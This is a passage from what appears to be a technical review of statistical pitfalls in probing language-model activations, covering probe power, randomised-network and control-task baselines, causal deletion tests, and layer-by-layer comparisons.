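which no longer contains s, and all 24 estimates were above 8. For gender in BERT, the estimate from matched pairs was 13.3, but the value that best fitted the mixed data was 3.0.

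If the formula's assumptions hold, a more flexible classifier can't beat it, because the best linear score already contains everything useful about the labels. In practice, flexibility reduced power. The linear probe detected the concept in 69 of 72 tests on real activations, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel classifier in 46. Kim and colleagues recommended flexible classifiers when data is plentiful, but 300 sentences is a small sample for layers this wide.

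The assumption about neutral sentences is the most doubtful one for ordinary text. "The person works as a nurse" doesn't mention gender, but most nurses are women. Hai and Li trained gender probes on sentences that named a group and applied them to neutral sentences about professions. The probes separated mostly male from mostly female professions with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. This does no harm in the main study, where the labels are random, but labels in a real collection of texts may follow the stereotype. When Hai and Li made three quarters of the neutral labels follow it, the AUC for small α levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling towards 0.5.

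### Why a perfect score cannot rank models

For matched pairs, α is 1 and the formula reduces to Φ(s/√2), which is 0.998 when s is 4. With 340 sentences in each class, the AUC is based on 340² = 115,600 pairs of scores. At a distance of 6.1, only about one of these pairs should be in the wrong order, and at larger distances there will usually be none. A perfect AUC therefore can't be used to tell how far apart two well-separated classes are. Age in GPT-2 XL and gender in Qwen both had an AUC of 1.000, although their estimated distances were 39.8 and 8.3.

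The mixed data sets do distinguish the models. Across the 24 combinations, the AUC at α = 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the estimated distance. The formula predicts almost no relationship at such large distances, so the correlation probably arises because a small sample is enough to find a good direction when the groups are far apart.

Comparing distances directly also avoids the ceiling, provided the researcher removes the bias from noise. Hai and Li take the square root of a whitened cross-validated distance, averaged over four random splits. In a test with 300 trials, 768 units and no true separation, the plain estimate was 3.24, close to the 3.2 that the bias formula gives, and the cross-validated estimate was 0.50.

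The distance is 0.50 rather than zero because it is a square root. The squared distance is only 0.25, well within the standard deviation of 0.74 for a single split of this size. Clipping negative estimates to zero before taking the root would also pull the average above zero. The remaining error can still mislead, because a true distance of 0.50 would mean an AUC of 0.64.

The distances also depend heavily on the wording. Hai and Li had a language model rewrite the matched pairs and kept 208 in which both sentences still named the right group. In the three models they tested, the AUC stayed at or above 0.98, but the distances fell to 24–57% of their original values. For gender in Qwen, the distance fell from 8.3 to 2.8. More varied sentences shrink a Mahalanobis distance, so researchers can use these distances to rank models only if every model gets the same sentences.

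Newer models may also give different distances. Five of the six in the study date from 2018 or 2019, and the sixth has seven billion parameters. All the sentences were in English, and each concept was a contrast between two groups marked by explicit words.

### When a null result is uninformative

A probe that performs at chance may mean that the layer doesn't separate the concept or that the study was too small to detect the separation. Hai and Li's formulas give the smallest sample for which a chance-level result counts as reasonable evidence for the first explanation.

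For a test at the 5% level to detect an effect 80% of the time, the true AUC has to exceed 0.5 by 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations. With equal classes, σ₀ is close to 1/√(3n), where n is the number of test inputs. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2.487²/[3(AUC − ½)²] ≈ 2.06/(AUC − ½)².

For a pooled cross-validated AUC, the standard deviation is up to 1.4 times as large, so n has to be 1.4² = 1.96 times as large. Inserting the mixture formula gives these approximate minimums:

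| Share naming the concept (α) | Large distance, separate test set | Large distance, cross-validated | Distance of 1, separate test set | Distance of 1, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32 | 62 | 310 | 610 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 450 | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| 0.05 | 870 | 1,700 | 11,000 | 21,000 |

A distance of 1 is large enough to give an AUC of 0.76 on matched pairs, but if only a tenth of the inputs mention the concept, a study with 1,000 inputs will probably miss it. When the share of inputs that mention the concept (α) and the distance (s) are both small, the AUC exceeds 0.5 by about αs/(2√π), and a separate test set must contain at least about 26/(αs)² inputs. Halving the share quadruples the number of inputs needed, so it is usually better to collect more inputs that mention the concept than more of every kind.

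The table is optimistic because it assumes the best possible probe. In simulations with a known distance, Hai and Li's probes reached 50% power only when the share α was 2 to 2.5 times the predicted value. Reaching that power at the predicted value would take roughly four to six times as many inputs. A study below the minimum can't support a null result, and even a study just above it may lack the power to do so.

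Hai and Li give the example of an auditor who tests a model on 100 sentences and gets an AUC of 0.55. With cross-validation and the wider standard deviation, the significance threshold is 0.63, so the result is not significant. But if 30% of the sentences named a group and the distance were 1, the best possible AUC would be 0.58, which is also below the threshold. The auditor would have got much the same result whether or not the model represented the concept, and should report that the sample was too small.

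The same calculation helps interpret null results from other studies. If each of the 106 reworded questions in the study of fine-tuning on incorrect answers supplied one example of each class, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.60. The near-chance scores are therefore good evidence that the near-perfect separation had disappeared, but a weak separation could have remained.

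## Comparing trained networks with random ones

Probes often beat chance on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The patterns in these networks are related to the labels, so the results aren't statistical false positives, but the relationship was already in the input and the random layers only passed it on. Comparing a probe with chance can therefore mislead, even when the test has the right threshold and plenty of power.

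### Why random layers keep so much of the input

Suppose every word has a random vector of 768 numbers, and a layer's pattern for a film review is the average of its words' vectors. Write rᵢ for the vector of word i and fᵢ for that word's share of the review. A linear probe with weights v gives the review the score

v · Σ fᵢrᵢ = Σ fᵢ(v · rᵢ).

The probe therefore gives each word its own score, v · rᵢ, and averages these scores over the review. If the reviews contain at most 768 different words, a suitable v can give each word any score, such as +1 for "wonderful" and −1 for "awful". With a larger vocabulary, the probe can't set every score independently, but it can still learn to count positive and negative words. This works because the random vectors identify the words, even though they carry no meaning.

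Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also produce different patterns for different inputs when their weights are random. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token pattern. The squared distance between the two patterns is a very smooth function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Some weights make the patterns differ, so random weights make them equal with probability zero, and training by gradient descent doesn't change this. The researchers also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same pattern. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) contains a similar theorem for every layer of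 a network with random weights.

A flexible enough classifier could therefore recover any label that depends only on the text, but the theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can. Bao and colleagues' probes stayed near chance on a Llama with random weights, probably because their true and false statements used much the same words. Some other labels are easier to recover from random weights. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) predicts the coordinates of Manhattan intersections from a network's activations. In the trained network, the probe explained 98.8% of the variance in both latitude and longitude at intersections it hadn't seen. With random weights, it still explained 53% and 47%. Those scores would look impressive if compared only with always guessing the average location, which explains 0%.

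### The randomised-network test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got significant results in some voxels because they hadn't corrected for testing so many. That correction removes the false positives in the salmon, but it doesn't help with a random network, where the effects can be large.

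The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic T, such as a probe's cross-validated accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B randomised networks with the same architecture.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each of them with the same inputs, fitting a new probe every time.
4. Count how many randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

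The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the trained network itself, just as a permutation test includes the real accuracy. With 100 randomised networks, the result is significant at the 5% level if at most four of them match or beat the trained network, since (4 + 1)/(100 + 1) is 0.0495.

This test varies only the weights and keeps the input sentences fixed, so a significant result may not hold for other sentences. The result also applies only to the trained network tested, not to every network trained the same way.

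The researcher also has to decide what to randomise, because each choice tests a different claim.

| What the researcher randomises | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|
| all the weights | training made the label easier to decode |
| the layers, but not the word embeddings | the trained layers do better than random layers given the same embeddings |
| one block of layers | the trained weights of that block matter |
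| the axes of the activation space, by a random rotation | the result depends on individual units |
| the labels | the patterns are related to the labels |

The paper also suggests comparing the network with partly trained versions of itself, which would show what later training added. But versions saved during one training run resemble each other, so 100 of them are not 100 independent samples.

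Comparing a network with rotated copies of itself can't test the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. If a rotation Q turns each pattern h into Qh, a probe with weights Qv gives the same scores on the rotated patterns as a probe with weights v gives on the originals, because (Qv)·(Qh) = v·h. Every rotated copy therefore ties with the original and p is 1, unless the researcher rescales the units before fitting. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances either. The comparison is useful for testing claims about single units, such as "unit 7 detects negation".

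### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The paper's first experiment tested whether linear probes could use BERT's activations to tell whether sentences from the film site IMDb were positive or negative. It averaged the activations over each sentence, fitted the probes to 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation, and repeated this on 100 networks with entirely random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. If the significance threshold was the usual 5%, then at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT.

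Counting words probably explains most of this. Averaging over the sentence suits a word-counting probe, and BERT adds each layer's input to its output, so information about the words can pass through random layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment from training. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement, because an accuracy of around 75% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

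In the second experiment, the probes labelled the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, the only layers where it was significantly higher than in the 100 random networks. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word can often label it correctly without using context.

These tests did not correct for the number of layers. BERT has 13 layers, counting the embeddings as one, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% significance level to 0.05/13, or 0.00385. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so no layer could have passed. Passing requires at least 259 random networks, and with exactly 259 the trained layer has to beat all of them. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer random networks. It gives a single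 p-value, which doesn't have to be corrected for the number of layers, so 100 are enough.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the 100 comparison networks kept Pythia's trained word embeddings and had random layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. In the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones.

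In the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' average. This is very strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. The paper calls the improvement slight, so the random networks' scores must have varied very little.

Word vectors can predict coordinates without any network. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses GloVe, a fixed list of vectors learned from which words occur together, and gets an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the directions associated with country names reduced accuracy the most. For latitude, the drop was about three times as large as the drop from removing directions associated with comparable random sets of words. The apparent map may therefore partly reflect associations between places and the countries that texts mention alongside them.

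### Giving words random labels

An older check, the control task, randomises the labels instead of the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied it to probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

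| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the most common way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably widen the gap between their accuracy on real and random tags.

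An ordinary permutation test would not have detected this problem, for the same reason that free shuffling does not detect leakage. A control task instead shuffles labels by word, so that every occurrence of a word gets the same label, and deliberately lets the same words appear in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang use it to measure how much a probe can gain by recognising words.

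Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on this network predicted 96.3% of the real tags correctly, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, so the trained layer was hardly better by accuracy alone. But the probe learned the random tags better from the untrained network (75.7%) than from the trained layer (65.2%). They conclude that probes on the trained layer depend less on recognising words and more on what ELMo has learned. If they are right, a trained layer can match a random one in accuracy and still contain information that the random one lacks.

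*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too easy and unlike real language. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task every word has only one tag. A lookup table can therefore solve the task without fitting any weights, by returning the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag is right for 15% of those, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or nearly 96%.

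Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's study it was higher for the untrained network. A difference in selectivity between two layers may therefore mean only that words are easier to recognise in one of them.

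Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used selectivity to compare two probes. The probe with generally higher accuracy was less selective, which suggests that it was memorising words.

Random labels can't rule out every way a probe might compute the answer itself. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that can draw on many tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, compared with 28% when the labels were random. The paper concludes that the probe reads out information the model already has instead of performing extra computation. But random labels can't be worked out from the questions, so a probe that solved the questions itself would also have scored at chance on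 them. Fitting the same probe to a randomised network would be a better check, because the probe would still have access to the text of each question but not to the trained model's work on it.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

A layer that doesn't beat random networks may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the BERT layers that failed its part-of-speech test still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it comes from the word embeddings and survives random layers. Chance is the right baseline for someone who wants to read parts of speech from layer 2, because for that purpose it doesn't matter where the information came from. A researcher who claims that BERT learned to work out parts of speech has to show that it beats the random networks.

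Outperforming random layers may not be enough to show that trained layers compute anything. Pythia's random layers lowered the R² for decoding coordinates from 0.45 at the embeddings to 0.38. Trained layers that merely copied the embeddings would have kept it at 0.45 and so outperformed the random ones. To claim that the trained layers work out where places are, a researcher should show that they improve on the embeddings as well as on random layers.

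### Whether the network uses the information

Decoding a concept more accurately than chance or a random network allows doesn't show that the trained network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* gives an example from an image classifier that counted objects. In its final layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations between images no longer changed the answer, which by then depended on a separate summary token.

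A common way to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and measure the network's accuracy. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, each pattern h becomes h − (h·w)w. Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy to mean that the network needed the information, and no drop to mean that it didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion may leave the information in place. Suppose two units both hold the value y and the probe reads only the first. Deleting the first unit disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second, and so can the rest of the network.

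Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks of five architectures. One task was to report, after each digit of a string, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Another was to track a sequence of permutations. In both tasks, the probe read the value that the network had to output, so the network must have contained it in some form. Yet deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by less than 5%. In one network, a newly fitted probe scored 0.988 after the deletion, compared with 0.987 before.

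Jiang then deleted one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, this removed 78% to 98% of the network's above-chance accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. In two pretrained language models fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, the procedure removed 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for random directions.

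The longer deletion can remove too much or too little. Taking out most of a layer may remove other things the network needs, and deleting random directions controls only for the number deleted. The deletion can also leave nonlinear information behind. In one training run, a new probe scored only 0.514 afterward, where chance was 0.5, but the network still solved the task.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* found that deleting the direction for nesting depth had almost no effect. Given Jiang's result, the network may still have used the depth, because other directions may have carried it. The additional tests in that paper suggest that the decoded structure does help to direct attention. The evidence that the network relies on attention to the top bracket is stronger, since blocking that attention lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared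 with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied Bürger and colleagues' truth probe to Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, while telling the model to answer factual questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of learned directions called features. They ranked its 16,384 features once by how closely they matched the probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

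They then deleted three equally large sets of features: some that ranked high on both lists, some that ranked high only on the probe's list, and some chosen at random. On statements they hadn't used for the ranking, this changed 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% of the answers. The paper's headline figures are 27%, 6% and 1%, but the 27% comes from deleting a larger set of features and testing on the same statements used for the ranking. The held-out figures still suggest that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features the model uses, though the probe's own features clearly had some effect. Antverg and Belinkov had similarly found that ranking single units by the difference between class means identified more of the units that affected the model's predictions than either of their probes did.

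Even the features on both lists may not represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model became no more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the deletion removes evidence for "True", but features that favour the word "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same result.

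## Comparing one layer with another

Most probing studies test many layers of a network and plot the results against depth. This can lead to claims such as "the concept emerges at layer 12", usually based on a result that was significant at layer 12 but not at layer 5.

A significant result at one layer and a non-significant result at another are not enough to show that the first layer separates the concepts better. Suppose a researcher scores trained probes on 300 new sentences, half of them true, and gets an AUC of 0.57 at layer 12 and 0.54 at layer 5. The threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 0.555, so only layer 12 passes. But each AUC has a standard error of 0.033. If the errors at the two layers were independent, the difference of 0.03 would have a standard error of 0.047, and two equally good layers would produce a difference at least this large in favour of layer 12 about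 26% of the time.

*The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, has a starker example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant.

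The mistake is common. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, researchers had reason to compare two effects, and in 79 of those they compared significance levels at least once instead of testing the difference. In one typical case, which closely resembles a layer scan, researchers test several brain areas, find a significant effect in one, and conclude that the effect is specific to that area. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues thought the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the faulty articles, so the conclusion isn't always wrong, but readers can't tell whether it is without the test.

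### A paired test

Two layers' scores come from the same sentences, so their errors are not independent. A sentence that is hard to classify at layer 5 is usually also hard at layer 12. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.033 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.015, and the same difference of 0.03 is now two standard errors from zero. Separate error bars for each layer can't show this because they don't include the correlation.

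A paired test does use it. In this made-up example, six templates each supply 100 held-out sentences, and the entries are percentages correct:

| Template | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| 2 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 3 | 47 | 51 | 4 |
| 4 | 66 | 73 | 7 |
| 5 | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| 6 | 58 | 61 | 3 |
| Mean | 56.5 | 61.5 | 5 |

Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give the difference in means a standard error of 4.1, because the templates vary a lot in difficulty. The difference between the layers varies little from template to template, so the mean of the paired differences has a standard error of only 0.6. If the layers were equally good, swapping their scores on any template would give an equally likely result. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible arrangements, and only the observed one gives a mean difference as high as 5, so the one-sided p-value is 1/64,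 or 1.6%.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference and works for statistics that don't split neatly by template:

1. Draw templates with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Calculate the statistic at both layers from this one draw.
3. Record the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

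Using the same draw for both layers preserves the correlation between them. If the researcher refits the probes in each round, all copies of a template must stay in one fold. With a cross-validated distance, the researcher has to exclude products between two copies of the same template, because those products would bring the bias back. Resampling finished scores is quicker but leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the probes. With as few as six templates, the interval will also be too narrow.

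### What depth does to each measure

An AUC has the same scale at every layer, but a distance may not. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and activations often grow with depth. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation in Llama-3-8B rises gradually to between 30 and 40 in the final layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the maximum is around 8,000.

Growth like this inflates the plain Euclidean distance, because the bias in the squared distance is proportional to the total variance of the activations. In the earlier example with 768 units and 150 trials per class, two classes with the same mean had an expected squared distance of 10.24. If the variance rises fourfold between two layers, this becomes 40.96, and the distance doubles from 3.2 to 6.4. A plot of distance against depth would show the classes moving apart even though their means are the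 same at both layers.

Cross-validation removes the bias in a squared distance, but the distance still depends on the scale of the activations. If one layer's activations are exactly double another's, its cross-validated squared distance is four times as large. Its standard error is also four times as large, so the evidence that the concepts differ is equally strong at both layers.

The population Mahalanobis distance, the one a researcher would get from unlimited data, doesn't have this problem. Suppose the next layer multiplies every pattern by an invertible matrix A. The difference between the means becomes Aδ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so the squared distance is

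(Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ) = δᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Aδ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The matrix A cancels out of the Mahalanobis distance. In the two-unit example, with a difference of (2, −2) and a covariance of 0.6, the squared Mahalanobis distance was 20. If the next layer makes unit 2 ten times as large, the squared Euclidean distance rises from 8 to 404, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is still 20. The best linear probe's accuracy doesn't change either, because its weights can undo A.

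Correlation distance does not change when all units are affected equally, but it can change when they are affected differently. The patterns 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 have a correlation distance of 0.5. Multiplying the third unit by ten gives 1, 2, 30 and 2, 1, 30, and the distance drops to 0.002, even though the third unit has the same value in both patterns.

| Measure | Variance rises fourfold, equal means | Every activation doubles | Invertible linear map |
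|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean distance | doubles | doubles | can change |
| Cross-validated squared Euclidean distance | averages 0, with four times the spread | quadruples | can change |
| Population Mahalanobis distance | stays 0 | same | same |
| Correlation distance between class averages | rises if the shared pattern stays the same | same | can change |
| AUC of the best linear probe, equal covariances | stays 0.5 | same | same |

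The guarantee for the Mahalanobis distance weakens when a researcher has to estimate the covariance. If the researcher shrinks the estimate towards its diagonal, rescaling single units still leaves the distance unchanged, but mixing units together can change it. Regularised probes have a similar weakness. Two layers with the same population distance can therefore get different estimates from 300 sentences, and a small difference between layers may reflect only how well the analysis suits each layer's covariance.

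### A few very large units

Real language models can resemble the example with the third unit. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early language models with 768 units per layer. Cosine similarity is the same as correlation except that it doesn't first subtract each pattern's mean, which makes little difference with this many units. They then calculated how much each unit contributed to the average similarity. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one unit accounted for at least 99% of it.

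A unit with a large constant value would make all patterns look alike without changing their ranking, but these units also affected the ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one unit from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so that unit had almost entirely determined which tokens were measured as similar. Euclidean distances gave similar results. Yet setting the dominant units to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. In BERT, the gap between the units' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller.

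The large units also distorted the comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that similarities in the last layers agreed poorly with people's ratings of how similar two words are, and concluded that those layers had lost general information about meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each unit by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities in the late layers then agreed with the ratings about as well as those in the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant units there also varied widely.

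Some newer models have the same problem. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, looked for a direction representing negation in six models. For each of four languages, they averaged the difference between the activations for 150 negative sentences and their positive versions. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the four languages' directions, before and after they set the largest unit to zero.

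| Model | All units | Largest unit set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With all units included, the two larger Gemma models seem to represent negation almost identically in every language, and the smallest seems the least consistent of the six. After the correction, the models are nearly indistinguishable. In the two larger Gemma models, the one unit accounted for 84% to 93% of each direction's squared length. Nguyen and colleagues could add or remove a "not" in the translations by adding these directions to the activations, but zeroing the unit beforehand changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average.

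Large values can also appear abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge at one layer in each model, then keep much the same size and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. Such values can shrink correlation distances. For example, if a layer has 767 independent units with a variance of 1 and one unit with a constant value of 10, two unrelated patterns have a correlation distance of about 0.88. If the constant is 100 at the next layer, the distance is 0.07. Distances between and within classes shrink by the same factor, so a plot would show the classes merging at that layer even though the other 767 units had not changed. Mehrer and colleagues' clustering index divides by the sum of the distances, which cancels the shrinkage if the large unit is constant.

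Averaging over tokens can make matters worse, because the largest values often occur at the first token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averages over all tokens had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words until the analysis left out the first token. Averaging can also mislead a probe by introducing sentence length as a cue. Suppose a unit has the value 8,000 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere. Its average is 800 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 727 in one of 11. If false statements tend to be longer than true ones, a probe can use this difference to tell them apart. Leaving out the first token removes the cue, while standardising only makes the unit's values smaller.

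These effects help explain why different measures can give different results for the same network. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that average cosine similarity changed very differently across the layers from the distance between nearest neighbours. Standardising each unit is a sensible default when computing distances. Subtracting each pattern's mean, which makes correlation distance suitable for fMRI voxels, barely reduces the effect of a single unit with huge values.

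### Choosing the best layer

Many papers scan all the layers and report the highest score. With 100 test trials, 50 from each class, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058. The largest of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 24 useless layers has an average AUC of

0.5 + 1.95 × 0.058 ≈ 0.61.

This is above 0.595, the threshold for a single layer. At least one of the 24 layers will pass that threshold by chance 71% of the time. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the threshold for the best layer must be about 0.67.

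Real layers resemble their neighbours, which makes the problem smaller. If the scores of every pair of layers correlated at ρ, the best layer's average excess would shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.8, the best AUC would average 0.55 instead of 0.61. Since the correlation depends on the network and the task, it is safer to use a method that doesn't require its value.

One such method is nested selection. The researcher scans the layers using only the training part of each fold, picks the best, and scores that layer once on the test part. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the result describes the whole selection procedure rather than any particular layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version with 12 layers and three folds. For each test fold, it picks the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. The highest accuracy in the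 plain scan was only 0.001 to 0.019 above the result of this method, depending on the task. The plain scan may overstate accuracy by slightly more than that, because in ordinary cross-validation the probes scored on the other two folds would have had the test fold in their training data, so the choice of layer was not fully independent of it.

A permutation test can also account for the search across layers. In each round, the researcher shuffles the labels once, applies that shuffle to every layer, and records the highest AUC across layers. The real maximum must then exceed a threshold set by these shuffled maxima. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlation between them, which keeps the threshold from being higher than necessary. *Readable, Faithful, Used* uses this approach to find which of 32 layers shows the largest effect from an intervention. It flips the signs of the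 effects identically at every layer, and reports that without this correction and another for related inputs, the average effects would have pointed to three wrong layers.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* instead runs 200 shuffles separately at each layer, so a result can be significant after a Bonferroni correction only if the correction covers ten layers or fewer.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen layer on fresh data. Before using its evaluation data, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer, out of 32, with the highest cross-validated AUC on the training data, taking the earliest if several tie. Matched pairs stay in the same fold. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) always uses a layer a little under halfway through the network in its main analysis. As a check, it also picks the best direction at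 each layer on one held-out split and reports that direction's AUC on another. The fixed layer's AUC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept. From three eighths of the depth onwards, the AUC varied by at most 0.04, so the choice among those layers hardly mattered.

The choice of layer can matter much more when the probe has to work on a different kind of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures the drop in AUC when probes trained on textbook-style medical text are tested on other styles. The average drop was 0.095 when the best layer was chosen separately for each style, but 0.160 when the layer was chosen using only textbook-style data. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone who has to pick a layer before seeing the new texts.

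None of these remedies shows that the best layer is better than the runner-up. That requires a paired test. The researcher should run the test on new data or repeat the choice of layer in every bootstrap round, because the highest score in a scan is usually due partly to chance.

### What published scans can support

Hai and Li scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for their four demographic concepts, giving eight combinations of model and concept. On matched pairs, the AUC was close to its ceiling at every depth, so only the mixed data, in which 30% of the sentences named a group, could reveal differences between layers. The last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points. In five of the eight combinations, the best layer was layer 1 or 2.

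They conclude that researchers should avoid the last layer, but its failure to come first in any of the eight scans is weak evidence on its own. If all 12 layers were equally good and the scans were independent, this would happen (11/12)⁸ ≈ 50% of the time. The gains are also partly luck, because the same scores were used to pick the best layer and to measure its advantage. The evidence for the early layers is stronger, since under the same assumptions layers 1 and 2 would win five or more of the eight scans only about 0.5% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the concepts shared sentence templates and the pattern was not predicted in advance. Still, a plausible explanation is that the groups differ in explicit words such as "man" and "woman", and information about single words is strongest near the input.

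Another scan found a case where the last layer was best. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on 50 computer science topics and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's identifier). They trained probes to recognise wrong entries from the activations, keeping all references on a topic on the same side of an 80/20 split. For authors, the AUC rose from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46. The AUC for titles was highest at layer 64, the last layer, and the AUC for years was highest at layer 2.

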